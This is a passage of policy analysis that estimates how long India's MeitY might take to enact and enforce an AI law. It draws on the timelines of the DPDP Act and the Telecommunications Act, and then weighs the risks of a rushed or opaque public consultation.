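The DPDP Act is the best-documented example of how long MeitY can take to turn a draft into enforceable duties. A committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, gave the government a first draft on 27 July 2018. The government introduced a revised bill in December 2019 and sent it to a joint committee of both Houses, which took two years and proposed 81 amendments. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, and MeitY published a new, shorter draft in November.

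The government introduced the new bill on 3 August 2023, both Houses had passed it by 9 August, and the President assented on 11 August. But no section of the Act took effect for more than two years. The government issued the rules in November 2025, with a phased start that runs until May 2027 (Nishith Desai Associates, *Technology Law Policy 2026*).

The table below applies the same pace to an AI law, assuming MeitY publishes a first draft bill in January 2027. The last column leaves out the failed attempt and counts from the November 2022 draft, which was enacted about nine months later.

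| Stage | Data protection law | Full months | AI law at the same pace | AI law without a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft to Act | July 2018 to August 2023 | 60 | January 2032 | October 2027 |
| Act to rules | August 2023 to November 2025 | 27 | April 2034 | January 2030 |
| Rules to full effect | November 2025 to May 2027 | 18 | October 2035 | July 2031 |
| Total | July 2018 to May 2027 | 105 | | |

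Even the quicker version would take four and a half years, and all but the first nine months of that would come after Parliament passed the Act.

There are good reasons to expect an AI law to take less than the full 105 months. The joint committee and the withdrawn bill took more than two and a half years, and the government could avoid that delay by starting with a shorter bill. It could write the rules while Parliament considers the bill, instead of waiting for assent. It could also let simple duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, start at once and give companies longer to prepare for tests.

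As telecommunications minister, Vaishnaw sponsored a quicker law, the Telecommunications Act, 2023. His department published a consultation paper in July 2022 and a draft bill two months later. The President assented in December 2023, and the first sections took effect in June 2024. If an AI consultation paper appeared in January 2027 and the law followed the same pace, the Act would receive assent in June 2028 and its first sections would take effect that December.

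In an emergency the government could act faster still by ordinance, which the President can issue on the Cabinet's advice when at least one House is not sitting. An ordinance has the force of an Act but lapses six weeks after Parliament reassembles unless both Houses approve a replacement. It could ban a specific dangerous practice, but it would be a poor way to set up a testing regime because companies would have to build their compliance around rules that might expire within months.

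An AI law could also take longer than the data protection law did. When the Srikrishna committee drafted that law, it could study the European Union's, which was already in force. India has fewer settled AI laws to copy, and the tests for frontier models change as the models do. Recruiting staff for a new regulator would add to the delay.

The next general election, due by about May 2029, sets a stricter deadline, because a bill pending in the Lok Sabha lapses when the house dissolves. The rules under the DPDP Act had still not been issued at the time of the 2024 election. If MeitY has not introduced an AI bill by late 2028, it may have to start again with a new Parliament and perhaps a new minister.

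An Act in 2028 therefore looks more plausible than one in 2032, though this judgement rests on only two precedents. It is harder to predict when companies will have to comply, since the government may control that date alone. Nishith Desai Associates report that MeitY indicated in closed-door meetings that it might bring forward the data protection rollout for companies including Big Tech. A government that can postpone a start date can usually bring it forward too, so companies cannot count on having until the last date in a timetable.

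### How a consultation can go wrong

The main risk of a late consultation paper is that MeitY will shorten the public comment period to make up the lost time. When it published draft rules on deepfakes on 22 October 2025, it first allowed 15 days for comments, then extended this to 22 days. A large technology company has lawyers who can respond in two weeks, but a disability group that wants to know how a labelling rule affects screen readers may need that long to find someone who can interpret the draft.

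A draft bill or draft rules with fewer than 30 days between publication and the deadline for comments would depart from the 2014 policy. Recording each promised date when an official announces it also helps, because a deadline can pass without any further announcement, as with the second copyright paper, which Hindustan Times described as overdue.

The public may also never see what others told the ministry. In its 2022 consultation on the data protection bill, MeitY promised to keep submissions confidential so that people could comment freely. This has some merit, because a start-up that depends on a large company's model might not criticise that company openly. But when a duty disappears between the draft and the bill, the public can't tell whether a company asked for its removal or what reasons it gave.

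India's telecom regulator publishes the comments it receives and then invites replies to them, so a consumer group can answer an operator's claim about costs. MeitY could do the same, withholding the names of people who have good reason to fear retaliation. If it publishes neither the comments nor the summary called for in the 2014 policy, readers would have reason to doubt any statement that "stakeholders" supported the bill.

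Private meetings are also a problem because companies whose lawyers heard that the data protection rollout might speed up could start preparing before anyone else. MeitY could publish a list of the people it meets about the AI paper and the subjects they discuss. Without that list, observers can compare the paper with public statements by NASSCOM and the other industry bodies on TPEC, but similarities would not prove that those bodies had influenced it.

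A bill can also look strict while leaving its main duties to later rules. The DPDP Act requires companies to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before they process a child's data, but leaves the method to the rules. Parliament voted in August 2023, and companies learned the final method in November 2025. An AI bill could similarly require developers to carry out "such tests as may be prescribed". Members of Parliament would then vote without knowing whether this meant a one-page questionnaire or three months of attempts to make the model attack a bank.

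Even if the government sets test methods and thresholds by rule, the Act itself should specify which dangers developers must test for, who checks the results and what happens if a model fails. Readers can quickly check any draft by searching for "as may be prescribed" and asking what each duty would still require if the government never issued the rule. It is a good sign if draft rules appear with the bill, and a bad sign if the bill sets no deadline for them.

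New models can make even a careful draft outdated. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. MeitY's December explanation suggests that the ministry wants to avoid the same problem. But developers will release more advanced models in 2027, and some will do things that no paper anticipated. If the ministry gives the same reason for another delay in the spring, it will be waiting for a pause in development that may not come.

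It could instead publish the paper with the encryption question marked as unsettled, ask for evidence on it and issue a supplement later. A bill could tie duties to what a model can do, such as finding unknown weaknesses in software, rather than to a list of current products. The bill could also require the government to review the thresholds every year and report the result to Parliament.
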